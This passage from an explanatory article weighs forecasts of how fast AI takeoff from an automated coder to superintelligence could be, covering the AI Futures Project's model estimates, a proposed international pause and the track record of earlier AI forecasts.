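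With better research taste, AI would get more out of the same experiments. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project roughly agree that the best human researchers get four times as much value from an experiment as median ones. They disagree more about how quickly AI will move through that human range, which Lifland puts at 2.3 on the model's scale, Brendan Halstead at 2.69 and Kokotajlo at 3. Lifland raised his estimate from 2.1 because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. In its preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. These results are some of the first direct evidence on research taste, but much of a researcher's judgement goes into questions without checkable answers.

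Forecasters also differ in how much they allow for better chips, more factories and a richer economy. When Lifland adjusted the December model's forecasts, he added only four percentage points to the chance of a takeoff of under a year, but 17 points to the chance of one under three years, mainly because the wider economy would have more time to help. If software progress stalled after 18 months, new chips could restart it.

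Halstead made a similar adjustment in August for the time from the Automated Coder to TED-AI. He gave equal chances to a maximum of two years, five years or ten years, or to no maximum. This halves the model's probability of a takeoff longer than five years and cuts its probability of one longer than ten years by three-quarters. He also gave a 25% chance to a minimum of six months, in case the model leaves out steps in AI research that must happen in sequence. Until that month, the model had left out one such step, retraining.

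Some of the remaining difference between forecasts comes from assumptions about what people will choose to do. Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't predict what would happen if governments intervened. The group's proposal *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox describe, has the United States and China agree to pause at TED-AI in the mid-2030s and reach superintelligence in 2040. The last part of the gap lasts several years in that scenario because people choose to delay. The group gives this or something like it a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

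Delay can also make a later takeoff faster. Kokotajlo warns that if an agreement broke down after years of building data centres, AI companies might race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. Plan A would therefore have countries destroy the new data centres if the deal collapsed. In the AI Futures Project's model, an early Automated Coder tends to come with a fast takeoff, but Kokotajlo suspects that even without an agreement, a late one could lead to a faster takeoff still, because so many chips would already be available.

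### How accurate the forecasts have been

In a RAND study, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues consider the methods for forecasting AGI immature. Forecasting how long the gap will last is harder still, because nobody has yet seen a takeoff to test forecasts against. Kokotajlo doesn't much trust his group's model on when the Automated Coder will arrive, and he trusts it even less on takeoff speed.

The group's estimates have changed a great deal. In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling of how much AI speeds up research took about 70% as long as the one before. In the December 2025 model, with median inputs and only research taste improving, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take just under ten months at the old ratio and about six and a half years at the new one. Takeoffs are faster than this in the full new model because it also includes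 growth in computing power. The change came mostly from a new way of estimating how quickly research taste improves, not from observing a slower takeoff.

Forecasts of AI progress before takeoff are easier to check. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public were among the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks anyone who had expected their six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done well.

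The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers forecast when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but AI did it in September 2026. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He blames some of his errors on not knowing whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He had often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued.

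*AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts. The AI Futures Project calculates that AI has progressed at 70% to 90% of the pace in the scenario, depending on which measures it includes and how it combines them. The scenario put Chinese models about six months behind the leading American ones, and the group now estimates a lag of about seven months. The scenario wrongly predicted that the Chinese government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and it overestimated how prominent AI would be in public opinion. It underestimated revenue. Todd notes that it predicted the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

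This is an impressive record for such a detailed scenario, though the group graded it itself. The group intended the scenario to show roughly the most likely course of events, but their median dates were mostly later than the scenario's, so they would have expected reality to run somewhat behind it.

### Why this record says little about takeoff

The length of takeoff depends on what happens after AI takes over AI research, particularly on whether better AI finds new ideas faster than ideas get harder to find. Two forecasters could disagree about that and still make the same predictions for 2025 and 2026. So if AI has progressed at 75% of the pace of *AI 2027*, it doesn't follow that the scenario's one-year takeoff would take 16 months. The 75% describes a period in which people still directed most AI research and companies kept buying more chips.

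Suppose we start out thinking a fast-takeoff model and a slow-takeoff model are equally likely to be right. Progress like that of the past two years had a 60% chance under the fast model and a 50% chance under the slow one. Seeing that progress should raise our confidence in the fast model only from 50% to about 55%.

Agreement between forecasting methods has the same limitation, because the methods agree only about when takeoff will start. The AI Futures Project now estimates when the Automated Coder will arrive in three ways, from time horizons, from AI companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up their programmers. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him nearly the same date, but the group admits it may have been subconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed its views.

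Todd's results also don't imply that the gap will be shorter than forecasters think. AGI and superintelligence could both arrive two years earlier than forecast, which would leave the gap the same length. The largest underestimates were in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, while Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment. The end of the gap depends on the skills AI learns last, and forecasters who underestimated its progress in mathematics could still expect it to be able to direct a hospital project sooner than it will.

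Some recent evidence is more relevant because it concerns AI's effect on AI research. Patel reports that METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's overall rate of progress on well-scoped tasks had doubled in a year. METR thought Anthropic's use of AI probably caused most of the acceleration. This suggests the feedback loop has begun, but a single doubling can't show whether the next will take more or less time. Well-scoped tasks are also the ones AI is already best at.

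Repeating such measurements as AI does more of the research would test the takeoff models much better. Forethought points out that the data needed to settle these questions is inside the AI companies.
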